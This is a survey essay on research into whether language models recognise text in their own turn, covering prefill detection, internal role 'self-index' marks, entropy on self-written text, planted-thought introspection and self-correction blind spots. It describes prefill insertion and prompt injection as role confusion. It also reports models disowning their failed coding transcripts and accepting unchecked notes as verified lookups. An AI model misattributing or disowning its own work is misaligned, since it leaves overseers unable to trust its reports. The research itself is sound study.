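### Text that someone else put in the assistant's turn

In the word-pair test, the model wrote everything under the assistant label. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) put text the model hadn't written under that label and asked the model whether it was the author. This question is harder because the label is the same whoever wrote the text, so the model can judge only by style and content.

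Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as tea or coffee. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept the questions on which it made the same choice every time, so they knew what that model would normally say. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the test.

Suppose a model always prefers indie games to blockbusters. The experimenters would insert text that argues for blockbusters (or, as a comparison, for indie games) in one of three places:

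- in the model's reasoning, which breaks off in the middle of a sentence for the model to continue. With closed models that don't allow this, they opened a block of "thinking" in the visible reply instead.
- in the first 25 or so words of its answer, again cut off mid-sentence.
- in a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for a final choice.

They then recorded whether the model showed what they call resistance, meaning that its final position departed from the inserted text. To measure detection, they asked the model in a follow-up turn whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

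Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the inserted texts that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged text it had written itself. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts it flagged and the share of its own texts it accepted, was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Opus can tell the texts apart better than those figures suggest. Even if it had wrongly flagged 1% of its own texts, its d' would be between about 1.0 and 1.9, and with no false alarms it should be higher. It misses most insertions because it is strongly biased towards answering "me", with a c of at least 1.4 on the same assumption, and answers "not me" only when the signs are strong. Ranjan's models were biased the other way after a delay. The two studies used different models and different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but together they make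 it hard to believe that language models have a general tendency to credit their own words to outside sources. Placing text under the assistant label may well make a model more likely to answer "me".

### Noticing and resisting

Whether a model spotted a foreign text was almost unrelated to whether it went back to its own opinion or went along with the text (a correlation of 0.08 across models, places and directions). In 32% to 40% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 either spotted the text but went along with it, or missed it but went back to its own opinion.

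| Where the inserted text was | Noticed it but went along | Resisted it without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Resistance is closer to a measure of which source the answer used. If Opus chooses indie games after an inserted speech for blockbusters, the speech did not determine its choice, but Opus needn't have made any judgement about who wrote it. A person who reads an old diary entry in favour of blockbusters might also choose indie games without suspecting a forgery. The comparison texts support this reading. For all eight models, the odds of departing from inserted text were between 6.5 and 32 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference as when it agreed. This difference had a weaker effect on detection, which depended more on whether the style was right.

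The other mismatch is worse for anyone who relies on direct questions about sources. In more than a quarter of trials with an inserted opening, Opus continued the argument to the end and then, when asked, said that some of the text wasn't its own. A model may have the information it needs to reject a claim and still build on it, because nothing in the conversation prompted it to use that information. But Wang and colleagues asked only after the continuation, so the model may have worked out the answer then, without having detected the inserted text while it was writing.

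### Claiming the work that succeeded

Wang and colleagues also asked models whether they had written the assistant's turns in transcripts of ordinary coding work. The transcripts came from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and each showed a model reading files, running tools and trying to fix a bug. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate on these.

Some models, including GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini, were more likely to claim a transcript as their own when the fix in it had worked. Wang and colleagues call this a success bias and suggest that the models confuse authorship with credit for the result. The bias could be rational, since a model that usually succeeds could treat a failure as weak evidence that someone else wrote the transcript. But it is a problem for an assistant that has to keep track of its own mistakes, because the assistant would disown the turns it most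 needs to correct.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of the transcript, even for most of its own successful work. Its record would look excellent if it were tested only on transcripts that weren't its own, because "not me" is the correct answer for all of them.

The models also used clues unrelated to the writing. In some transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its judgement, and the results changed when the experimenters removed them. The wording of the question also made a large difference. Testing whether a model recognises its own work requires that both sets of transcripts went through the same software and have similar success rates.

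### Recognising a style

Earlier studies of self-recognition mostly showed a model a passage, without any surrounding conversation, and asked whether the model had written it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models could recognise their own output and favoured it when grading text. Later work suggests that such tests detect resemblance to the model's usual style.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested whether the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B could recognise its own one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero for human writing and famous texts. But it gave a similar probability for summaries by the base model, the version without chat training, as for its own. G. takes this to mean that the model recognised text it could have produced.

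In the main experiment, G. had the model play 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare, and summarise 30 articles as each one. Each character then judged who had written the summaries, as did the ordinary assistant, which was given no character to play. The assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. It was wrong to disown the pirate's summaries if the author is the model, and wrong to claim the librarian's if the author is the character the model was playing.

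The characters were fairly good at claiming their own summaries, with an average probability of 0.78, but their mistakes were oddly asymmetric. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

To explain the pattern, G. measured entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about each next word as it reads. The larger the gap between the ordinary assistant's entropy on a text and that of the character that wrote it, the less likely the assistant was to claim the text (a correlation of -0.81). So the assistant mostly disowned texts that it found harder to predict than their writer did. Predictability can't fully explain the pattern, because the model also disowns famous texts, which it predicts very easily.

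This comparison with the writer stopped working for the pirate and other strongly marked characters. A better predictor was how much more certain the character was about a text than the ordinary assistant would have been. G. tried each of the other characters in the assistant's place, and none worked as well as a general baseline. On this account, when a model playing a pirate is asked whether it wrote something, its answer depends on whether the pirate or the ordinary assistant is the more likely writer. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. A rule built on these measures predicted the judgements of characters it hadn't been fitted to with a correlation of 0.47, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

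Because these passages were quoted in the question, they had no role labels of their own. The test therefore can't show what a model does when the label and the style disagree, for example when a user pastes in a paragraph that an assistant wrote. Li and colleagues come closer to testing this when they ask "who wrote this message?", because they keep the text the same and change only the label.

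## How models mark their own text internally

Researchers can record every step of the calculation an open model performs to answer a question like "who wrote this message?" A model processes text in layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, it computes an internal state for every token, which is a list of thousands of numbers that can depend on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. If a model keeps track of which text is its own, these numbers must differ in some way between its own text and text from other sources. Even if that difference exists, the model might not use it when asked who wrote something.

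### The same text under three labels

Li and colleagues looked for such a difference in 25 open models from 14 developers. They wrote 150 deliberately dull texts, such as a description of a ledger page with three entries, with no "I" or "you", no instructions and no role names. They put each text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, and compared the internal states. They describe the state at a given layer and token like this:

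- h(r) ≈ c + [r = A] · u + e(r)

Here h(r) is the state when the message has role r, and c is the part that depends on the content and is the same under every label. The bracket [r = A] equals 1 for an assistant message and 0 for any other, so u enters the sum only when the text is labeled as the model's own. Li and colleagues call u the self-index. The remainder, e(r), includes differences between the user and system versions.

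If u is large compared with e, the user and system versions of a text should have similar states, and the assistant version should stand apart. To measure this, Li and colleagues use a ratio of distances:

- R = distance(user, system) ÷ average of distance(assistant, user) and distance(assistant, system)

The ratio R is 1 if all three versions are equally far apart, and it approaches 0 as the assistant version moves away from the other two. The user and system roles each have a ratio of the same kind. A layer counts as carrying the mark if the assistant's ratio is the lowest of the three for at least 80% of the 75 texts set aside for testing. A model qualifies if it has at least one such layer beyond the first third of its depth, and 13 of the 25 models did.

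That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because some models should pass by chance. One of the three roles always has the lowest ratio, and since the labels are the same for every text, the same role will often be lowest across all of them.

Two findings that accompany the mark are more convincing. In Qwen3.8-27B, where all 64 layers carry the mark, the difference between the assistant version and an outside version is as large in the last third of a message as in the first, while the difference between the user and system versions halves. The mark also accompanies a change in the model's next-word predictions. Li and colleagues measured how far these predictions shift between assistant and outside labels, relative to the shift between user and system labels. The ratio was typically about 5 in models that carried the mark and could also identify which messages were theirs, 1.3 in models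 that only carried the mark, and 0.5 in models that did neither.

### Carrying the mark and using it

To test recognition, Li and colleagues asked each model who wrote the previous message: "you (the AI assistant)", the user or the system. A model passed if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Seven models passed, and all seven have the mark. If passing and having the mark were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. Six other models have the mark but didn't pass. The table shows some of the results from when the models could reason before answering.

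| Model | Layers with the mark (message text) | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for other messages (at most) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | 97% | 0% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% | Yes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 of 45 | 46% | 3% | Yes |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% | Yes |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 9% | 0% | No |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 30 of 64 | 0% | 0% | No |
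| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 64 | 0% | 0% | No |

The researchers wrote all of these texts, so passing the test shows that a model can read the label but not whether it would recognize its own writing.

The threshold for passing is also low. EXAONE passes even though it doesn't identify five out of six of its messages as its own, and it isn't obviously different from GLM-4.6V-Flash, which fails. The finding that no model recognises its messages without the mark also depends on the cutoffs. Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, has no mark under the 80% rule, yet it gave "you" a higher probability for the assistant version of 136 of the 150 texts. It didn't pass because the difference was small (66% against 59% on average). Under a 70% rule, Moonlight would have the mark. I would therefore conclude only that clear recognition needs a clear mark, and draw no conclusion about the borderline models.

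The layout of the conversation matters too. In the main test the message comes first, so under the assistant label the assistant seems to speak before being asked anything. Li and colleagues also tested 17 models with a user request before the message. In this more natural order, Gemma-4-31B showed the mark and recognised its own messages, though it had done neither in the main test. As in the main test, no model without the mark recognised its own messages.

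Many chat templates label assistant messages with more than the role name. The template for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block before the model's earlier answers. When Li and colleagues removed this block and let the model answer without reasoning, it identified only 10% of its messages as its own, instead of 79%, and the mark remained in just nine layers, all close to the input. With reasoning, it still identified 63%.

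All seven models that passed the main test have templates with some addition of this kind. Such an addition can't be essential, because Gemma-4-31B's template has none and the model still recognised its messages in the natural order. But a developer who removes one while tidying up a template could weaken the model's ability to identify its own turns, even if the role names stay the same.

The template also makes it harder to tell where the mark comes from. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but don't have the mark. Li and colleagues conclude that architecture alone doesn't produce it, and they suspect that it forms when developers train models as agents, which have to keep their own records apart from everything else. However, the two older models' templates don't add the empty block, so the models differ in template as well as training. The fairest comparison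 is probably the one with reasoning and no block, where Qwen3.8 claims 63% of its messages as its own and Qwen3.6 claims none, which points to training.

### Removing and installing the mark

So far, the mark and the answers only go together. To find out whether the answers depend on it, Li and colleagues edited the internal states of six models, one of them in two modes. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most. (A direction is a fixed combination of the thousands of numbers in a state.) They then replaced the values along those directions:

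- new state = x + (yB - xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the state they are editing, y is the state of the same text under the other label, and B is the matrix of the eight directions. The edit changes x only along these directions. To remove the mark from an assistant message, they gave it the values that the same text has as a user message. To add the mark to a user message, they gave it the values that the text has as an assistant message.

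After removal, every model claimed at most 7% of its own messages. Installation made every model claim some user messages, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Replacing eight random directions usually did little, although it closed about a third of the gap in one small model, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B. The edits didn't cause general damage, since the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two-digit numbers with at least 93% accuracy.

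Li and colleagues also used a guessing game to test the models without asking them about authorship. The system message explains that a "setter" thinks of a number and a "guesser" tries to find it. A later message reads, "I'm the setter for this game." If that message is under the assistant label, the model is the setter and should say "Go ahead"; if it is under the user label, the model should guess a number. Before any edits, five of the seven set-ups did this perfectly in a short check. MiMo and EXAONE acted as the setter almost regardless of the label, so the researchers did not run the edits on them.

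The table compares the two tasks. For the direct question, it gives the share of the original gap between assistant and user messages that each edit closed. For the game, it gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the model acted as the setter, under two wordings of the rules. (With one of the wordings, gpt-oss-120b failed a control question.)

| Model | Question, mark removed | Question, mark installed | Game, mark removed | Game, mark installed |
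|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning | 100% | 65% | 0 and 0 | +5 and +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 99% | 71% | -41 and -4 | 0 and 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 60% | -53 and -36 | +56 and +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 52% | -100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 9% | -8 and 0 | +52 and +66 |

No edit moved the game results in the wrong direction, and every combination of model and wording responded to at least one edit. So more than one kind of behaviour depends on the mark. But the edits affected the two tasks differently. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 stops claiming its messages when the mark is removed but still plays the game perfectly. GLM-5.3-Flash rarely claims a user message with an installed mark, yet acts on it in more than half of the games. One possible reason is that the edits left the role header unchanged, so a model can still use it to tell whose turn was whose.

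Some evidence suggests that models also track speakers in relative terms. *Slot Machines* (2026) examines how models store what people mention in a conversation, and finds separate parts of the internal state for separate entities. One of these "slots" holds what the current speaker mentioned earlier. It contains the assistant's mentions during an assistant turn and the user's during a user turn, so neither speaker has a slot of their own. This distinguishes the current speaker from the other one, but it is not a fixed tag for the model's own words.

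### Lower uncertainty on the model's own writing

To learn about authorship, one needs text that the model actually wrote. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how models process their own answers and those of other models. They used entropy, the measure of uncertainty from G.'s study of characters:

- H = -Σ p · ln(p)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 nats if one token has probability 1, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 2.3 if ten are. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, which is about the entropy of six equally likely tokens.

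Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways besides authorship, so G. and Lindsey also had five models of 27 to 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models'. Predictability alone doesn't explain this, because if Llama's answers, for example, were just easier to predict, the other four models should have had lower entropy on them too.

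Llama's entropy was lowest on its own text whether that text was in an assistant turn, in a user turn or outside the chat format, but the label also had an effect, with the largest gap in the assistant turn. The base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on the same answers, and the format had only a modest effect.

G. and Lindsey estimate a three- to fourfold reduction overall. But the gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers grew with model size, from none at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

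They also followed one model, OLMo 3 32B, through its training, since its developer has published a copy from each stage:

- The base model made no difference between its own text and that of other models.
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, entropy was lower on its own text under the assistant label only. Elsewhere it was higher than on other models' text.
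- After preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers, the advantage appeared under every label.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap further.

It is surprising that the effect appears so early, because neither fine-tuning nor this kind of preference training requires the model to learn from answers it has just produced. G. and Lindsey suggest that it may build up by itself. Models are less certain after a surprising token and more certain after an unsurprising one. They measured this by adding a single token to a text and recording the change in entropy, which roughly followed a straight line:

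- (H' - H)/H ≈ a · (S - H)/H + b

H and H' are the entropy before and after the token, and S is the token's surprise, -ln(p). The slope a was similar in the base and chat models. The constant b was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat format, so in that format entropy fell even when a token's surprise equalled its expected value, H. When G. and Lindsey pushed the internal states towards those that normally follow a surprising token, entropy rose, which suggests that the model's internal record of surprise is part of what changes the entropy.

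A model mostly picks words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text contains few surprises, and each unsurprising word makes the next prediction a little more confident. This process doesn't require the model to identify itself as the author, and the same words written by someone else would have the same effect. G. and Lindsey call the effect "recognition", but I think "familiarity" is the safer word.

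### Saying so is a separate process

Models can sometimes also report that part of an answer isn't theirs. G. and Lindsey gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Chat models tend to settle on a topic before they write their first word, usually the same one each time. The researchers started the answer with "Haggis is", let Llama continue, and then asked it whether someone else had written the opening. Across the five subject areas tested, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The inserted opening also raised the entropy of the text that followed.

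The model's verdict on whether its answer was prefilled does not seem to depend on the same record of surprise as the entropy does. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored internal states of the open request with those of a specific one, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The probability of "prefilled" dropped below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the other. The reverse replacement made the model label an answer it had chosen freely as prefilled. The replacement still worked after the whole answer was finished, just before the verdict, so the model must compare the answer with the request at that point. When they carried over only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same. The rest of the change reproduced the full effect.

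So foreign text can affect a model's predictions by one route and its reports of that text by another. This may explain why noticing inserted text was so weakly related to resisting it in the behavioural tests by Wang and colleagues. It is less clear what the reporting route compares. G. and Lindsey believe that the model checks its answer against a stored intention, but the states they replaced also contain the request. If those states make the request appear to be "Describe haggis", the model could accept an answer about haggis and flag one about pizza by comparing the answer with the request, whatever it had intended to say.

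A model's internal states can also hold information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models can tell human from AI writing in German. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Laubrock then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the internal states, on six open models. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Counts of words and short phrases also separated the texts, so the information was easy to find.

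Training base models into assistants made their answers worse on average, by 0.34 in d'. This doesn't necessarily contradict the OLMo results, where the same kind of training created the advantage on the model's own text. Whether an AI wrote a text is a different question from whether the model itself wrote it, and lower entropy is not an answer to either. Laubrock's result is closer to that of the six models that carry the self-index but don't use it when asked, because in both cases the model's internal states contain relevant information that it doesn't use in its answer.

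### Planting an intention

A better test of stored intentions would keep the request the same and change only what the model had been about to say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, came close to this with Anthropic's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then filled in its answer with a random word unrelated to the sentence, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, Claude Opus 4.1 normally said it was an accident.

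He then ran the conversation again, but added a pattern that stands for bread to the model's internal states while it read the sentence, before the inserted word. He had obtained this pattern earlier by recording the model's internal state when someone asked it to talk about bread and subtracting the average state for other words. With the pattern added, the model often accepted "bread" as its intended answer and made up a reason why it had thought of it.

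Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and three controls make the result more informative:

- A pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't just accepting anything because its states had been disturbed.
- The right pattern had no such effect if he added it only after the inserted word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant it.
- He checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the pattern had not simply replaced what it was reading.

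These controls suggest that the model compares the word in its turn with something it computed earlier. If it only reread the transcript and judged whether "bread" was a likely answer, the planted pattern wouldn't fool it. However, the pattern may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so "bread" would look like a sensible reply even if the model kept no record of an intention. The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, since a person can also repeat a sentence exactly and misunderstand it. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between rereading the input and consulting a finished intention.

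This internal trace is the closest thing found in models so far to the records of mental effort that people use to identify their own thoughts. It is unreliable, though, because a false trace made the model claim a word it never chose. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which are now well behind the leading models, and weaker in other Claude models. These experimental conditions would not arise in ordinary use.

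### Noticing something odd without knowing what

Most of the follow-up work concerns another test by Lindsey, in which the experimenter tells the model that someone may plant a "thought" in its internal states and asks whether it notices one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the planted thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. It never reported a thought in the 100 trials where none was planted.

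In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They planted the concept only while the model processed the first exchange and stopped before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what remained in its stored states. At first it answered yes in only 0.3% of cases. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the rate rose to 39.9%, against 0.8% when no concept had been planted. Even without the document, the signal was strong in the middle and later layers, but the final layers suppressed it. A developer who looks only at a model's answers could therefore underestimate how much information it has.

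The advice in the prompt doesn't always help. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, and Qwen did best with a vague question and meaningless filler text.

Researchers disagree about whether such models can identify what they have detected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a planted thought in up to 54% of coherent replies, but named the right concept in no more than 14%. The word "apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses. Wrong guesses were not related to the planted concept, which suggests that the model did not have partial knowledge of it. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual,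 and that the planted pattern then gradually pushes it towards talking about the right topic.

Qwen also said yes to some of the control questions. With a thought planted at one of the better layers, it agreed 29% of the time that it now felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it noticed a planted thought, but a good part of the detection rate at other layers seems to come from a tendency to agree.

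Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence on the other side. When they offered their model a list of nine concepts, its later layers nearly always favoured "programming" when that was the right answer. They usually favoured "death" and "truth" when those were right, but never "cats" or "bread". This rules out pure noise but doesn't settle the dispute, because a leftover trace of "death" could make the word more likely without the model registering anything about its own state.

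Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether a model can tell an internal disturbance from an external one, a question more relevant to source errors. In some trials they planted a concept in the model, and in others they only wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the simpler test, often reported a planted thought when the concept was only in the prompt. They still couldn't tell the two apart when the experimenters offered "someone changed the text" as a separate answer. In people, this would count as a failure of reality monitoring.

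These objections are weaker against the inserted-word experiment, where a pattern for the wrong concept didn't work, so the content must have mattered in some way. But none of these three studies repeated that experiment, and the evidence for it still comes from one company's models.

### When style and label disagree

The self-index suggests that many models represent the role label clearly. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a text's style can affect a model's representation of who is speaking more than the role label does. These results seem hard to reconcile, especially since both studies tested gpt-oss-20b, which has the self-index and recognises its own messages.

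I don't think the findings of Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues conflict. Li and colleagues used the same neutral text under every label, so style could not affect the comparison, and even a fairly small effect of the label would show up. Ye and colleagues looked at cases where style and label point to different speakers. A model can respond reliably to the label when nothing else differs and still give more weight to a strong style when the two disagree. The findings would conflict if the self-index stayed dominant when the text sounded like somebody else, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

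The entropy results also suggest that models combine the two cues, wording and label, and that training affects how much they rely on each. G. and Lindsey's Llama had lower entropy on its own text even under the user label, so the wrong label didn't cancel the effect of the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo had lower entropy on its own text only under the right label.

For a deployed assistant, a short factual statement such as "the lamp arrives on Friday" should therefore be a fairly easy case, because it has little style and the model can rely on the label. Errors should be more common when a user pastes in a polished answer from another chat, or when the assistant's own notes come back under the tool label. A test could combine the two designs by putting neutral text, text in the model's usual style and text in a typical user's style under each label, then measuring how far style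 and label each move the self-index. If style moves it further than the label does, clearer role markers alone won't prevent these errors.

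## Whether models rely too much on what they wrote earlier

A model can attribute its own text correctly and still give it too much weight. For example, an assistant may plan a customer's day off around a guess that it knows it made. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on a related preference in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. They gave models a question with two passages, one written by a language model and one from Wikipedia, and checked which passage the answer came from.

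### Generated passages against retrieved ones

Tan and colleagues took questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and had each model answer them once from a retrieved passage alone and once from a generated passage alone. They kept a question only if both answers appeared in their passages and exactly one was right. The model then answered again with both passages, given in random order. The researchers had asked for generated passages about as long as the retrieved ones so that length would not affect the choice.

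The models mostly followed the generated passage. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 gave the right answer 91% of the time when the generated passage contained it, but only 18% of the time when the Wikipedia passage contained it. GPT-3.5 and the larger of two Llama 2 models did about the same. The smaller Llama 2 scored 71% and 22%.

GPT-4's preference for its own passage is more reasonable than it seems, because that passage was right in 1,120 of these conflicts and the Wikipedia passage in 763. Always following the generated passage would have scored 59.5%, and GPT-4 scored only slightly higher, at 61.5%. Its main weakness was that it could hardly distinguish the right passage from the wrong one. The preference was not justified for the smaller Llama 2, whose own passages were right only about half the time.

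Tan and colleagues tested several explanations, including that a model favours a generated passage because it agrees with the model's stored knowledge. To test this one, they selected questions on which the model's answer without any passages differed from the answers in both the generated and retrieved passages. GPT-3.5 still gave the generated passage's answer 68% of the time and the retrieved passage's answer 13% of the time, so agreement with stored knowledge can't be the main cause.

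Wording seems to matter more. Generated passages shared about twice as many words with the question, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. That is only a correlation, because Tan and colleagues found it hard to get models to write passages that answered the question without resembling it. They could manipulate completeness, though. Retrieval systems cut articles into pieces of fixed length, so a retrieved passage may stop before it has made its point. When the researchers let the models write longer passages and cut those off too, the preference shrank. They measured it as:

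- preference = (G - R) / (G + R)

G is the share of answers that match the generated passage, and R is the share that match the retrieved one. When both kinds of passage were truncated, the preference fell from 0.61 to 0.22 for the larger Llama 2 and from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5.

Models also favoured passages by other models, though usually less than their own. Much of the preference therefore seems to be for text that is complete and to the point, whoever wrote it. The models received both passages as source material for their answers, so the experiment can't show how much they rely on their own earlier messages.

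### The same false claim in different slots

Suppose an assistant guesses that a package will arrive on Friday and keeps planning around that date even though the tracking page now shows Monday. It may have confused its guess with something the customer said. It may have correctly identified the guess as its own but given it too much weight. Or it may be keeping to what the conversation has established, and would have done the same with a claim from anyone else.

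An experimenter can separate these explanations by putting the same false sentence in a user message, an earlier assistant message or a document, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the final answer follows it. A version without the sentence shows how often the model would have made the error anyway. The experimenter also asks the model where the claim came from, preferably in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't prompt the model to check the claim.

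| Explanation | Weight of the claim in the assistant slot | Source the model names |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken source | The same as a claim from the source it wrongly names | The user or the document |
| Excess trust | More than the same claim has in the user slot | Itself |
| Consistency with the conversation | About the same as in any other slot | Itself |

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran part of this experiment on 14 open models that don't reason before they answer. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Each error appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and Tsui counted how often the model still reached the right result:

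- blind spot = 1 - (share right with the error in the model's turn) / (share right with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The models could correct many of these errors but often didn't when the errors appeared in their own turn. A tendency to stay consistent with the whole conversation can't explain the gap, because it would also lead models to leave the user's errors uncorrected.

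The two versions also differ in the position of the error. When the error is in the model's own turn, the model is partway through an answer and has to interrupt it to make a correction, whereas after a user's message it starts a new answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of role from that of position. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap without changing any label. In the two small models that Tsui examined internally, the word barely moved the internal states along the direction that distinguishes the model's errors from the user's. Pushing the states along that direction also made the models correct themselves more. So the role matters, but so does a tendency to continue an answer already begun, which Tsui attributes to training examples that rarely contain a correction. An experimenter could remove the difference in position by putting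 the error in a completed assistant message and then having the user ask for the final answer.

Models that reason before answering had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn than in the user's. The size of the effect also depends on the errors being planted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answers to the rest, in which case attributing the mistakes to the user wouldn't help.

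*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how seeing its own completed answer affects a model. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. The transcript either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden.

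Some of this is ordinary consistency. A model picks its words partly at random, so when it is unsure and can't see its first answer, it may answer differently the second time. If it can see that answer and has learned nothing new, repeating it is reasonable. But seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it, although its own earlier choice is not new evidence. The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues presented the answer as another model's. This suggests that the model trusts its own answer too much rather than mistaking it for someone else's, since that mistake should also have made the effect disappear.

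When advice contradicted them, the same models gave it more weight than the adviser's stated accuracy justified. An assistant like this might stick with Friday while nobody objects, then give it up too readily when the customer does, even if Friday was right.

### When a note comes back as a lookup

A model's earlier text can come back to it under a label other than "assistant". *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes an agent that concludes, without checking, that a customer is on the enterprise plan and saves this as a note. Four days later, a new session gets the note back as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp, and it looks like something the agent looked up.

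Bronder tested a much simpler case, in which Claude Opus 5 had to name an item's colour code or abstain. Bronder planted a wrong code in different places. The table combines three studies.

| Where the wrong code was | How often the model gave it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| Earlier assistant message | 0 of 22, and 0 of 24 in a repeat |
| Tool result | 14 of 24, and 7 of 24 in the repeat |
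| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| Tool result that the user had announced | 57 of 60 |
| Plain text that the user had announced | 60 of 60 |

The zeros may only show that Opus 5 followed its instructions, not that it distrusted its own statements and trusted tools. The instructions told it to retrieve a particular record, and the assistant's statement was not that record. When the user announced both records in advance, plain text worked as well as a tool result, but Bronder never announced the assistant's statement as a record.

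The "unchecked" mark should worry developers more. It did not reduce the number of wrong codes, and when the planted code was correct, the model gave it in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the mark. These are small numbers from one artificial task, and the rate for tool results halved between two runs four days apart. In an earlier run, Bronder gave the model a tool for checking codes, and the model used it in all 144 conversations and was always right.

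The three explanations are harder to tell apart when the text is a guess the agent saved earlier. The tool label doesn't show who wrote the note, so trusting it is a mistake about authorship even if the model reads the label correctly. A proper test would save the same sentence once as the agent's own guess and once as a verified entry, and vary whether the record states which it is.

### Stored knowledge, users and documents

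To judge whether a model trusts its own words too much, we need to know how much it trusts other sources. Li, Chu and colleagues (not the group that studied role labels) measured this in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), using multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They recorded each model's unaided answer, then added a right or wrong claim from a user, from a document, or one from each in both orders.

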